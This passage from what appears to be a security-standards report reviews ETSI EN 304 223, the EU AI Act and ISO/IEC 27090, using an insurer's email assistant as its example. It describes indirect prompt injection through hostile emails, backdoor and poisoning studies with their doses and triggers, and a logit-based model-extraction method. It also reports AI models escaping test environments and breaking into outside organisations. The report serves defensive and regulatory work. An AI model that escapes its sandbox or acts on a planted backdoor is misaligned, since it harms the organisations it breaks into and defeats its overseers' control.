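Principle 5 starts with a comprehensive inventory of assets and the connections between them (5.2.1-1). The insurer would list the model and its version, the system prompt, the mailbox and database connections, any test data and the logs. Without this inventory, the insurer could not tell which systems a stolen password or a faulty model affects. It shall also keep track of versions (5.2.1-2) and adapt its disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI (5.2.1-3).

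The requirement to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) applies to End-users, who include staff, as well as to the three main roles. The draft code had stated that End-users were not expected to implement it.

The first requirement of principle 6 is to review access controls for models, data and APIs (5.2.2-1). The model company shall protect its API, for instance by limiting how fast a customer can send queries (5.2.2-2), which slows model extraction. Developers shall also use separate environments for development, and keep non-public training data only in the training and development environments (5.2.2-3). If the insurer trained the model further on old customer emails, it could not leave copies of the emails on the servers that run the assistant. The insurer shall also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4), and write, test and maintain plans for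 incidents and recovery (5.2.2-5).

All six provisions of principle 7, on the supply chain, are requirements. An Operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model shall be able to justify the choice in writing (5.2.3-2), and shall share the document with End-users (5.2.3-2.2). Developers and Operators shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3), so the insurer cannot rely only on the model company's published scores. ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to repeat. The insurer could run a general test of reading comprehension, but it would learn much more about security by writing a hundred hostile emails and seeing what the assistant does with them.

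The insurer shall also tell its staff before it updates a model (5.2.3-4). With a hosted model, it can do so only if the model company gives it advance notice, so it would be wise to require that notice in the contract.

Principle 8 covers documentation. Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others (5.2.4-1.2). The hashes help a company that downloads a model, but not the insurer, which never receives a file and has to trust that the model behind the API is the one it paid for.

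The provisions on system prompts are hard to reconcile. Developers *should* keep a log of changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3), but they *shall* create an audit trail that includes the lifecycle management of prompts (5.1.2-3). Engineers could therefore disagree about whether the log is compulsory. ETSI recommends version control for a chatbot's system prompt in its advice on 5.1.2-3, which supports the stricter reading. Keeping a log is also easy, so the insurer has little reason not to.

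Principle 9 covers testing. Developers shall test everything they release as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1), and Operators shall test before deployment, with support from Developers (5.2.5-2). They *should* use independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1), and Developers *should* share their findings with Operators (5.2.5-3). The insurer can therefore conform by having its engineers test their own work. techUK reported a large shortage of people with these skills, which is a fair reason not to make independent testing compulsory for every firm. The model company has less reason to withhold its findings, because it already has them.

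### Deployment, maintenance and end of life

Under principle 10, which applies in the deployment phase, Operators shall tell End-users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored (5.3.1-1), provide guidance on using the system (5.3.1-2) and point out its limitations and likely failures (5.3.1-2.1).

It now matters who counts as an End-user. The customers' emails contain details of accidents, illnesses and bank accounts, but an insurer that counts only its staff as End-users would tell staff how their own data is used and leave customers to its privacy notice. Data protection law still applies to the insurer, as ETSI points out, so customers would have some protection, but not from this provision.

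Developers and Operators *should* also support End-users and "Affected Entities" during and after an incident (5.3.1-3). ETSI defines Affected Entities as people and technologies that AI systems or their decisions do *not* directly affect. DSIT created the group to cover people who are not End-users, such as consumers affected by somebody else's use of AI. Read literally, however, the definition excludes a customer whose policy leaks because of the assistant, since that customer is directly affected. The "not" may be a mistake that nobody noticed in any of the three versions.

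Principle 11 covers updates. Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again (5.4.1-2). techUK had asked what makes an update "major", but the standard doesn't define the term. If the model company replaces the model with one that writes better but is easier to manipulate, the insurer may regard this as either a new product or routine maintenance.

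Principle 12 requires Operators to log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches (5.4.2-2). If a hostile email made the assistant put a stranger's policy details into a draft and a busy employee sent it, the insurer's log would record the lookup. The insurer would still conform if nobody read the log for six months. The log would help investigators afterwards, but an unread log would not stop further leaks. Small organisations may find constant analysis expensive, but ETSI could have required some review and let each Operator decide how often to do it.

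Both provisions of principle 13 are requirements, but neither is clearly written. An organisation that retires a model or system shall involve the Data Custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2). The principle's title mentions model disposal, but this provision does not list the model among the things to delete. An organisation that transfers or shares ownership of a model or training data shall "securely dispose of these assets" (5.5.1-1). This makes sense for a transfer, where the old owner should not keep a copy, but taken literally it also requires an organisation that shares a model with a partner to delete that model.

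### When nobody can fix the threat

Some threats have no fix, and provision 5.1.3-2 sets out who has to warn whom. Suppose the model company finds that its model is open to indirect prompt injection. No provision mentions this attack by name, although the standard's introduction does. If the company cannot resolve it, the warning travels in two steps:

1. The Developer shall tell the System Operator, so that the Operator can include the threat in its own threat modelling.
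2. The System Operator shall tell the End-users, so that they know about it.

The warning *should* describe the risk in detail, with its possible effects and recommended actions. In the draft code, Developers had to inform both Operators and End-users, but the standard makes the Operator responsible for informing End-users.

ETSI uses almost the same case in its guide. The Developer of an application that summarises documents should warn Operators that it may be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, so that they can take precautions such as checking PDF files. The insurer could scan attachments, narrow the assistant's access to the database and tell staff to be suspicious of any draft that mentions another customer.

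The provision is useful because an insurer that knows about the weakness can decide not to connect the assistant to anything dangerous. A stricter rule that allowed Developers to release only products without known flaws would block almost every language model that reads outside text.

But each step in the chain in 5.1.3-2 passes the problem to someone with less power to solve it. The model company can retrain the model, and the insurer can restrict its access. A support worker with eighty emails to answer can only read carefully, and will not see instructions in white text on a white background. The UK government had decided against issuing guidance for consumers because it thought the burden of security should not fall first on them. The chain still ends with End-users, and a one-line notice that the assistant may follow hidden instructions would meet the requirement.

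The standard does not require anyone in the chain to stop using the system. Operators must apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3). If the insurer does not regard its customers as End-users, they never receive the warning, even though their details could leak.

### Where two honest readers would differ

Many requirements depend on judgement, so two insurers with the same assistant could both follow the text in good faith and do different things. The table shows how this could happen and what the guide adds.

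| Wording | One insurer | Another insurer | Advice in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review training "regularly" (5.1.1-1) | Every month | Every two years | Anything from continuous to annual, depending on risk |
| Use "appropriate" to the sensitivity of the data (5.1.2-5) | Trains the model on old claims, since only staff see the drafts | Removes medical details first | The Data Custodian reviews the uses and checks them against the data protection impact assessment |
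| Permissions "only provided as required for functionality" (5.1.2-6) | Access to every policy, since any customer may write | Access only to the sender's policy | Detailed limits on each connection, and as little data as possible |
| Controls in line with "corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3) | Treats prompt injection as a low risk | Treats it as a high risk | A scoring system based on impact and likelihood |

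The guide is most helpful on permissions, where its advice clearly supports the second insurer. A review every two years is also hard to defend under the guide. It separately advises large organisations to review their training material at least once a year.

It is less helpful with "appropriate". It specifies who should decide and which document to consult, but not the answer, so two careful Data Custodians could still disagree about the medical details.

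To illustrate risk tolerance, ETSI rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The insurer's assistant falls between the two because it makes no decisions about people but reads emails from anyone who knows the address. A sensible insurer would rate the risk as high, because strangers can email the assistant and it has access to private records, but the guide does not specify a rating for this case.

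Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights could be confidential (5.2.1-4.2). "Proportionate" may be the word in the standard most open to interpretation, because the provision does not specify whether protection should be in proportion to the value of the model, the strength of the likely attacker or the size of the Developer's budget. A start-up with a valuable model and little money would need much stronger protection if the measure were the model's value than if it were the budget.

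Even with better examples, the guide could not resolve such disagreements, because it is only a Technical Report and ETSI allows organisations to meet the provisions in other ways. It also does not explain how to verify that an organisation has met them. ETSI left that to a separate specification, TS 104 216.

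## Checking conformity, and the place of these standards in EU law

An insurer that wants to prove its assistant meets EN 304 223 has no official test to use. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* listed TS 104 216, the planned specification for such checks, as still in development in January 2026, and there has been no sign of a published version since. For now the insurer can assess itself and declare the result, or pay an outside auditor, but either way someone has to devise the tests.

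### How ETSI did it for consumer devices

ETSI has been through this before. It published its consumer device baseline, EN 303 645, in June 2020, and a test specification for it, TS 103 701, in August 2021. The baseline's best-known provision deals with default passwords. Once a device is no longer in its factory state, each password shall be unique to that device or chosen by the user. A smart doorbell would go through the check roughly as follows:

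1. The manufacturer declares which provisions the doorbell meets and describes how, listing every way to log in and where each password comes from.
2. A tester reads the description. If it includes a maintenance login with the same password on every doorbell, the product fails.
3. The tester then tries the doorbell itself, looking for logins that the manufacturer left out and checking that the passwords work as described.
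4. The doorbell passes only if both the description and the device meet the provision.

National agencies also built labels on the baseline, but a product can carry one without having been tested in a laboratory. The lower two of the four levels in Singapore's label rely on the manufacturer's own declaration, and the upper two add laboratory tests. Germany's federal cyber agency checks whether the manufacturer's declaration is plausible before granting its label.

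EN 304 223 will be harder to test. A tester can buy a doorbell and take it apart, but many of the AI provisions concern an organisation's internal practices. The table shows how an assessor might check four requirements for the insurer's assistant. These tests are illustrative because ETSI's own are not available.

| Requirement | Possible test | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets (5.2.1-1) | Compare the list with the systems that are running | Whether anything is missing |
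| Give the system only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6) | Use the assistant's account to request a stranger's policy | Whether the database refuses |
| Re-run evaluations on a released model (5.2.3-3) | Ask for the results | Whether any results exist |
| Withstand adversarial attacks | Send the assistant hostile emails | Unclear, because there is no agreed pass mark |

A competent auditor could check the first two today. For the last one, ETSI would have to choose a set of attacks and a maximum failure rate. A fixed set of a thousand hostile emails would make results comparable between suppliers, but they would soon tune their systems to it. If each auditor wrote new emails, the test would be more realistic but the verdicts would be less consistent.

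### Continuous auditing

The insurer's assistant can also change overnight if the model company updates the model behind the API. A certificate from last spring would then describe a different system. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) replaces the periodic audit with automated checks that run throughout a system's life. It comes from ETSI's committee on testing methods rather than from TC SAI. It is not tied to one standard, so the insurer could use it with EN 304 223.

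The organisation first chooses the rules it wants to check the system against. It then identifies the relevant qualities and risks, and turns the rules into measurable requirements. Software collects evidence during development and operation, compares it with those requirements and updates the system's conformity status.

One of ETSI's two worked examples is a support-ticket assistant that might leak personal information, which is close to the insurer's case. The insurer might start from the provision on permissions and count the drafts that contain a policy number that isn't the sender's. It could run this count every night and treat even one such draft as a failure.

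This would expose a bad model update much sooner than an annual visit would. But the count would miss a draft that described a stranger's illness without giving a policy number, so it matters who chooses the measurements. ETSI provides for self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification. An insurer that assesses itself may be tempted to measure what it already does well. ETSI also expects users of the method to have technical expertise and suitable infrastructure, which a firm of ten people probably lacks. Some requirements, such as due diligence on a supplier, don't produce nightly data.

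### What the AI Act requires

This kind of evidence may satisfy a customer, but the EU's AI Act has its own cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15 for high-risk systems and in Article 55 for the most capable general-purpose models.

High-risk systems include many of those used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The insurer's email assistant is probably not one of them, but a system that sets prices for its health insurance would be. Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system has to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

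- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with pre-trained components;
- evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- model flaws.

The list does not mention prompt injection, but a provider could hardly ignore it. The Act describes evasion as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, and an email containing malicious instructions fits that description.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which makes protection against weight theft a legal duty. The Act does not define "adequate". Providers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose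 AI to show compliance.

### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of compliance

EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one. A standards body can publish a harmonised standard only after the EU requests it, as ETSI (2025) explained in TR 104 065, which compares the AI Act with ETSI's work article by article.

For the AI Act, that request went to CEN and CENELEC. The Estonian catalogue is consistent with this, though a catalogue can be out of date. Its entry for ETSI's standard lists "None" under directives or regulations, while its entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* names the AI Act. A provider can still offer its work on EN 304 223 as evidence that it meets Article 15, but it would have to persuade the authorities of each point. Following a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of conformity.

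The standard meant to provide that presumption is the draft prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, wrote it at the Commission's request to support Article 15(5), and an annex sets out which of the Act's requirements it is meant to cover. According to DIN (2026), the German standards institute, it leaves out conventional cybersecurity and is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service.

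The draft follows the Act closely. Providers determine the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then choose measures against each of the five problems in Article 15(5). The draft has separate clauses, for example, on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning. It covers threats to generative AI, including language models, in about a page at most.

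The CEN-CENELEC draft differs most from EN 304 223 in testing. It has clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality and red teaming, and on what testers should assume the attacker knows. It also has a clause on acceptance criteria, which an assessor would most want added to EN 304 223. Whether these criteria provide a usable pass mark will depend on the final wording.

CEN-CENELEC opened the draft for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. A formal vote, publication and citation in the Official Journal were still to follow, and the text may change before then.

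The standards are late, and the EU has postponed the duties that depend on them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026, and one of its recitals refers to the "delayed preparation of standards". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Applies to | Date | Standard or code |
|---|---|---|---|
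| Article 15 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | prEN 18282, in draft |
| Article 15 | High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2028 | prEN 18282, in draft |
| Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Code of practice |

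Even with the extra time, the schedule may be tight. CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the quality management standard 15 months after its enquiry started in October 2025. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would come out in August 2027, and providers of recruitment systems would have less than four months to apply it, even if the Official Journal cited it immediately.

### Enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models

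The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission announced the start of this enforcement at the beginning of August in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission acts through its AI Office and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to correct problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can by itself lead to a fine.

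The Office may not have enough people to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

EN 304 223 covers attacks on AI systems, so a developer could probably meet every provision and still have an incident like those of summer 2026, in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Article 55 of the AI Act is broader, and the Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address.

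Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites an October Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the August round. The Commission asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

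Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### The research exemption

If the Commission opens cases, the companies may have a good defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are released on the market". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. Because both incidents happened during testing, some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to them. The argument looks strongest for OpenAI, which found that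 a research model for internal use only "had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the legal powers exist. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Andrš argues that models used only in-house may still be covered. One of the Act's recitals partly supports this, since it exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

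The Commission's case is easiest to make where a company had already released the model, because the provider then clearly had to assess and reduce its risks. The case is much harder to make for a research model that nobody outside the company could use. A broad exemption would, oddly, exclude the most capable models from the rules during testing before release, when their makers know least about them. But that is a better argument for amending the Act than for interpreting it as if the exemption did not exist.

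Even if the Commission wins, its strongest remedy, taking a model off the market, may not help. It achieves little if the model was never on sale, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

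## ISO/IEC 27090: guidance on threats to AI systems

ISO/IEC 27090 describes attacks on AI systems and suggests what to do about each. It applies to organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI, so both the insurer and its model company could use it. It is guidance and sets no requirements. Unlike ETSI's standards, it is not free. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) listed the final draft from €233.60, an expense that a start-up may notice but a large insurer will not.

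### What the standard contains

The standard has three main clauses, according to the commentary *ISO/IEC 27090*. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI, clause 6 covers the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. These interactions matter because one mitigation can create the need for another. For example, if an insurer logs every query to catch someone copying its model, it must also protect the private messages stored in the log.

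Annex A maps attacks to the life cycle and to assets, so the person responsible for training data can look up the relevant attacks. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data.

The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model stealing, prompt injection and privacy attacks such as membership inference. It also covers output injection, in which a model's answer carries an attack into the next program that uses it. Each threat gets about a page, which describes what it is, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. The standard also lists more than 100 references that provide longer treatments (IsecT, *AI security standard at FDIS*, 2026). An engineer new to the field could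 start with the standard, but would need the references to choose between defences.

After starting work in 2022, the committee took comments on a first draft until March 2024, as Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090* (2024) shows. A 46-page draft for wider comment followed in April 2025, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025-04* (2025), and ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft as reaching its approval stage on 12 March 2026. The 2025 draft, as listed in ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025), addressed "security threats and failures", while the published standard addresses "security threats and compromises". The new wording is narrower, because a system can fail from a bug or a power cut, but "compromise" suggests an attack.

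### Beside ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 specifies an information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to decide what to protect and to check that it is doing so. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a similar system for managing AI and covers much more than security. Auditors can certify an organisation against either standard. ISO/IEC 27090 adds the technical knowledge that both leave out, and its advice on detection and mitigation draws on ISO/IEC 42001.

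The AI Exchange is a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security advice. Its *使用による脅威*, a Japanese edition of the chapter on threats through use, compares existing standards with what an AI system needs, including for monitoring. ISO/IEC 27002, the catalogue of controls that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001, covers logging and monitoring but doesn't detail the patterns that attacks on AI leave. ISO/IEC 42001 covers monitoring only in the abstract. An insurer certified to both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore log its AI assistant's traffic without ever looking for an account that sends ten thousand unusual questions to try to copy the model.

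The insurer would have to find ISO/IEC 27090 for itself. ISO's new overview of the documents related to ISO/IEC 27001, published in July, lists telecommunications, cloud services and energy utilities in its contents, but not ISO/IEC 27090, which came out three months later (ISO, 2026). A certified company turns to the AI guidance only if its own risk assessment identifies attacks on AI as a problem. This is sensible if the company knows it has AI systems worth attacking, but it works poorly when, for example, the marketing department has connected a chatbot without telling anyone.

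### The argument about scope

IsecT, which runs a website on the ISO/IEC 27000 standards, argues in *AI security standard 27090* that ISO/IEC 27090 leaves out too much. It says the text concentrates on deliberate, malicious attacks and gives little attention to design flaws, bugs, power problems, insiders, or harm to anyone other than the organisation that owns the system. The standard also omits criminals' use of AI and the use of AI for defence. IsecT also objects to the emphasis on detecting threats, since some general-purpose controls, such as least privilege, work whether or not anyone notices an attack.

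IsecT concedes that the committee had a hard job. It says AI risks and controls change daily, while an ISO standard takes three years or more to develop.

The case for a narrow scope is that other documents already cover the rest. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* covers only threats to assets specific to AI, such as model parameters, and leaves the protection of other assets, such as a user database, to existing security advice. A security team then adds the AI material to its existing programme. OWASP is not neutral, since it says it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, but the argument is good because repeating general advice on backup power would make a standard longer without making it more useful.

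The argument is weaker for insiders. Ordinary controls on staff access help, but someone who is allowed to write training examples can poison a model without breaking into anything, and a conventional security team may not regard a folder of example answers as dangerous. The committee also cannot separate attacks on AI from attacks that use AI as neatly as the scope implies. For a study in October 2026, researchers had a commercial language model write a large and varied collection of poisoned documents.

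### How much poison it takes

Until recently, many researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model. If so, large models would be safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and did extra runs of the two smaller sizes with half and double that amount.

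The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Repeating every combination three times produced 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

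The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the old assumption had been right and an attacker had needed 0.1% of the text, they would have had to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poisoned documents, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. If so, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant the same 250 documents.

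Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They found it again in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, which is another reason to take IsecT's point about insiders seriously.

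The figure of 250 has been cited more widely than the study justifies. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and more of a nuisance than a danger. The largest model was small by commercial standards. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% was poison, then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's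 own computer could set off the backdoor.

| Model size | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with a rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these rates, an attack counts as successful if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. This makes the rates look high, but it is fair if an agent will meet the trigger many times. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command. They also scored as well as clean models on capability tests, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have found nothing wrong.

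The dose was much larger than in the earlier study. In this dataset, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried far smaller shares, in single runs, and the trigger still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. So a backdoor from a dose close to Souly's can survive clean training, but much less reliably than the 92.7% might suggest.

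A third study, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always constant. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They deleted every answer with a detectable trace of the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Many of those models then named the target when asked for their favourites. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A possible reason is that clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does not counteract the backdoor, whereas every ordinary answer shifts a general attitude back towards normal.

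Developers can't assume that untrusted data is safe because it makes up a small percentage of the training set. A rule that accepts a supplier because it provides only 1% of the training set would have allowed Souly's attack, which needed far less data than that.

### What filters, records and retraining can do

A developer can look for poisoned data before training. NIST warned some years ago that training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter successfully, so software has to do most of the checking. Software would probably catch crude poison such as Souly's, because long runs of random text are easy to spot. But the best poison in Hu's study read like ordinary technical writing, with no unusual format to search for.

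Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model was told exactly how the attack worked and which target it promoted, then removed suspicious examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. Their judge and word-frequency filters did stop more conventional poisoning. The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, which fits a dishonest supplier better than a stranger posting on the web. Filtering is still worth doing against the stranger, but it can't make a dishonest supplier's data safe.

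Records of where data came from, such as the source and collection date that EN 304 223 recommends noting, help a developer find out whether it collected data later reported as poisoned. Suppose a researcher reports that somebody planted poisoned pages on a group of programming forums in January. A developer with good records can check within hours whether it collected those pages, and whether it did so before or after January, instead of having to guess.

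The date matters because web pages change. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so a respectable source is not enough to show that a page was clean when a developer copied it. Records also need protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises developers to ensure that nobody has tampered with data at any point in the life cycle. Cryptographic hashes can reveal changes made after collection, but not poisoning that was already in the page when the developer collected it.

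Records identify poison only after somebody has found it by other means, then. They are still worth keeping, because they cost little.

The evidence is mixed on whether further training on clean data can remove a backdoor from a model known to be poisoned. In the language-switching experiment, clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In Hu's study, the file-path backdoor in the largest model succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7% after the last.

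It is safer to delete the poisoned documents and retrain from a point before the model saw them. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the original model and repeat a fairly short process. If it was in the main training data, the developer has to pay for the whole run again, and few companies would do that for anything less than a serious backdoor. In both cases, the developer needs the records to identify which documents to delete.

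Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of origin with audits of the whole dataset and of the finished model. Their audits of finished models sometimes revealed an attack, but did worse when a password kept the behaviour hidden. An operator can't do much of this for a model it rents, but it can limit what the model can access so that an undetected backdoor does less damage.

ISO/IEC circulated its draft for comment six months before Souly's paper appeared and published the final text in the same month as Hu's. Because research on poisoning is still changing, an engineer should treat the standard's page on it as an introduction and check what has been published since.

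### Why query limits do not stop model extraction

The usual defence against model extraction is to limit queries, as EN 304 223 suggests. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists rate limits among its controls, along with access control, monitoring and less detailed confidence scores. OWASP recommends setting the limit per user where possible.

A copier who needs *Q* answers and has *k* accounts, each limited to *r* questions a day, needs *Q*/(*r* × *k*) days to collect them. With a limit of 1,000 questions a day, collecting a million answers would take almost three years with one account but only ten days with a hundred. The developer can lower *r*, but the copier can compensate by opening more accounts. Opening and hiding those accounts costs the copier money, but a lower limit also annoys honest customers who have a lot of work to do.

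No limit can fully prevent someone from copying a model through its answers, because copiers want the same good answers as paying customers, and a developer that stopped providing them would have no product.

How much an attacker can learn also depends on what each answer contains, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed. A language model's last layer multiplies a fairly short list of internal numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. Because the table stays the same from one answer to the next, an attacker with enough sets of scores can use ordinary linear algebra to find the length of the list and recover the table, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

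The researchers extracted this layer from two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also worked out the length of the list for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole layer would cost under $2,000. The other layers stayed secret, so nobody could have used the result to run a copy of the model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Limiting the number of queries would barely have hindered such a cheap attack, so restricting the detail in the answers was the better defence.

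Copiers in 2026 did not need such details because they used distillation, which means training one model on another's written answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported the same month that it had found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning.

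By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily use more, so a limit low enough to stop a typical account in the campaign would also have stopped many legitimate customers. Similarities between accounts reveal such a campaign, such as shared payment details or thousands of users asking the same kinds of question in the same format. A developer can look for these similarities and check who its customers are before giving them large allowances.

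These reports come from companies with a commercial interest in discouraging imitators, and they give query counts without establishing how much the copies gained. Part of any improvement would have come from the copiers' own data and engineering. But the scale of the querying is good evidence that well-funded rivals consider the answers worth the effort, and that per-account limits did not stop them. A smaller developer is more likely to miss such a campaign, because it sees only its own traffic and may have nobody to study it. Guidance that tells smaller developers to limit queries should also tell them to count queries across accounts.

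## ISO/IEC 27091 and privacy attacks on trained models

Someone who can query a model may be able to learn about the people in its training data. ISO/IEC 27090 covers each of these privacy attacks in about a page. The same subcommittee has drafted a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27091, devoted to privacy. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its assistant's model on 10,000 old claims so that the drafts sound more like its staff. The claims describe injuries, illnesses and burglaries, and the model may retain some of those details.

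### The draft standard

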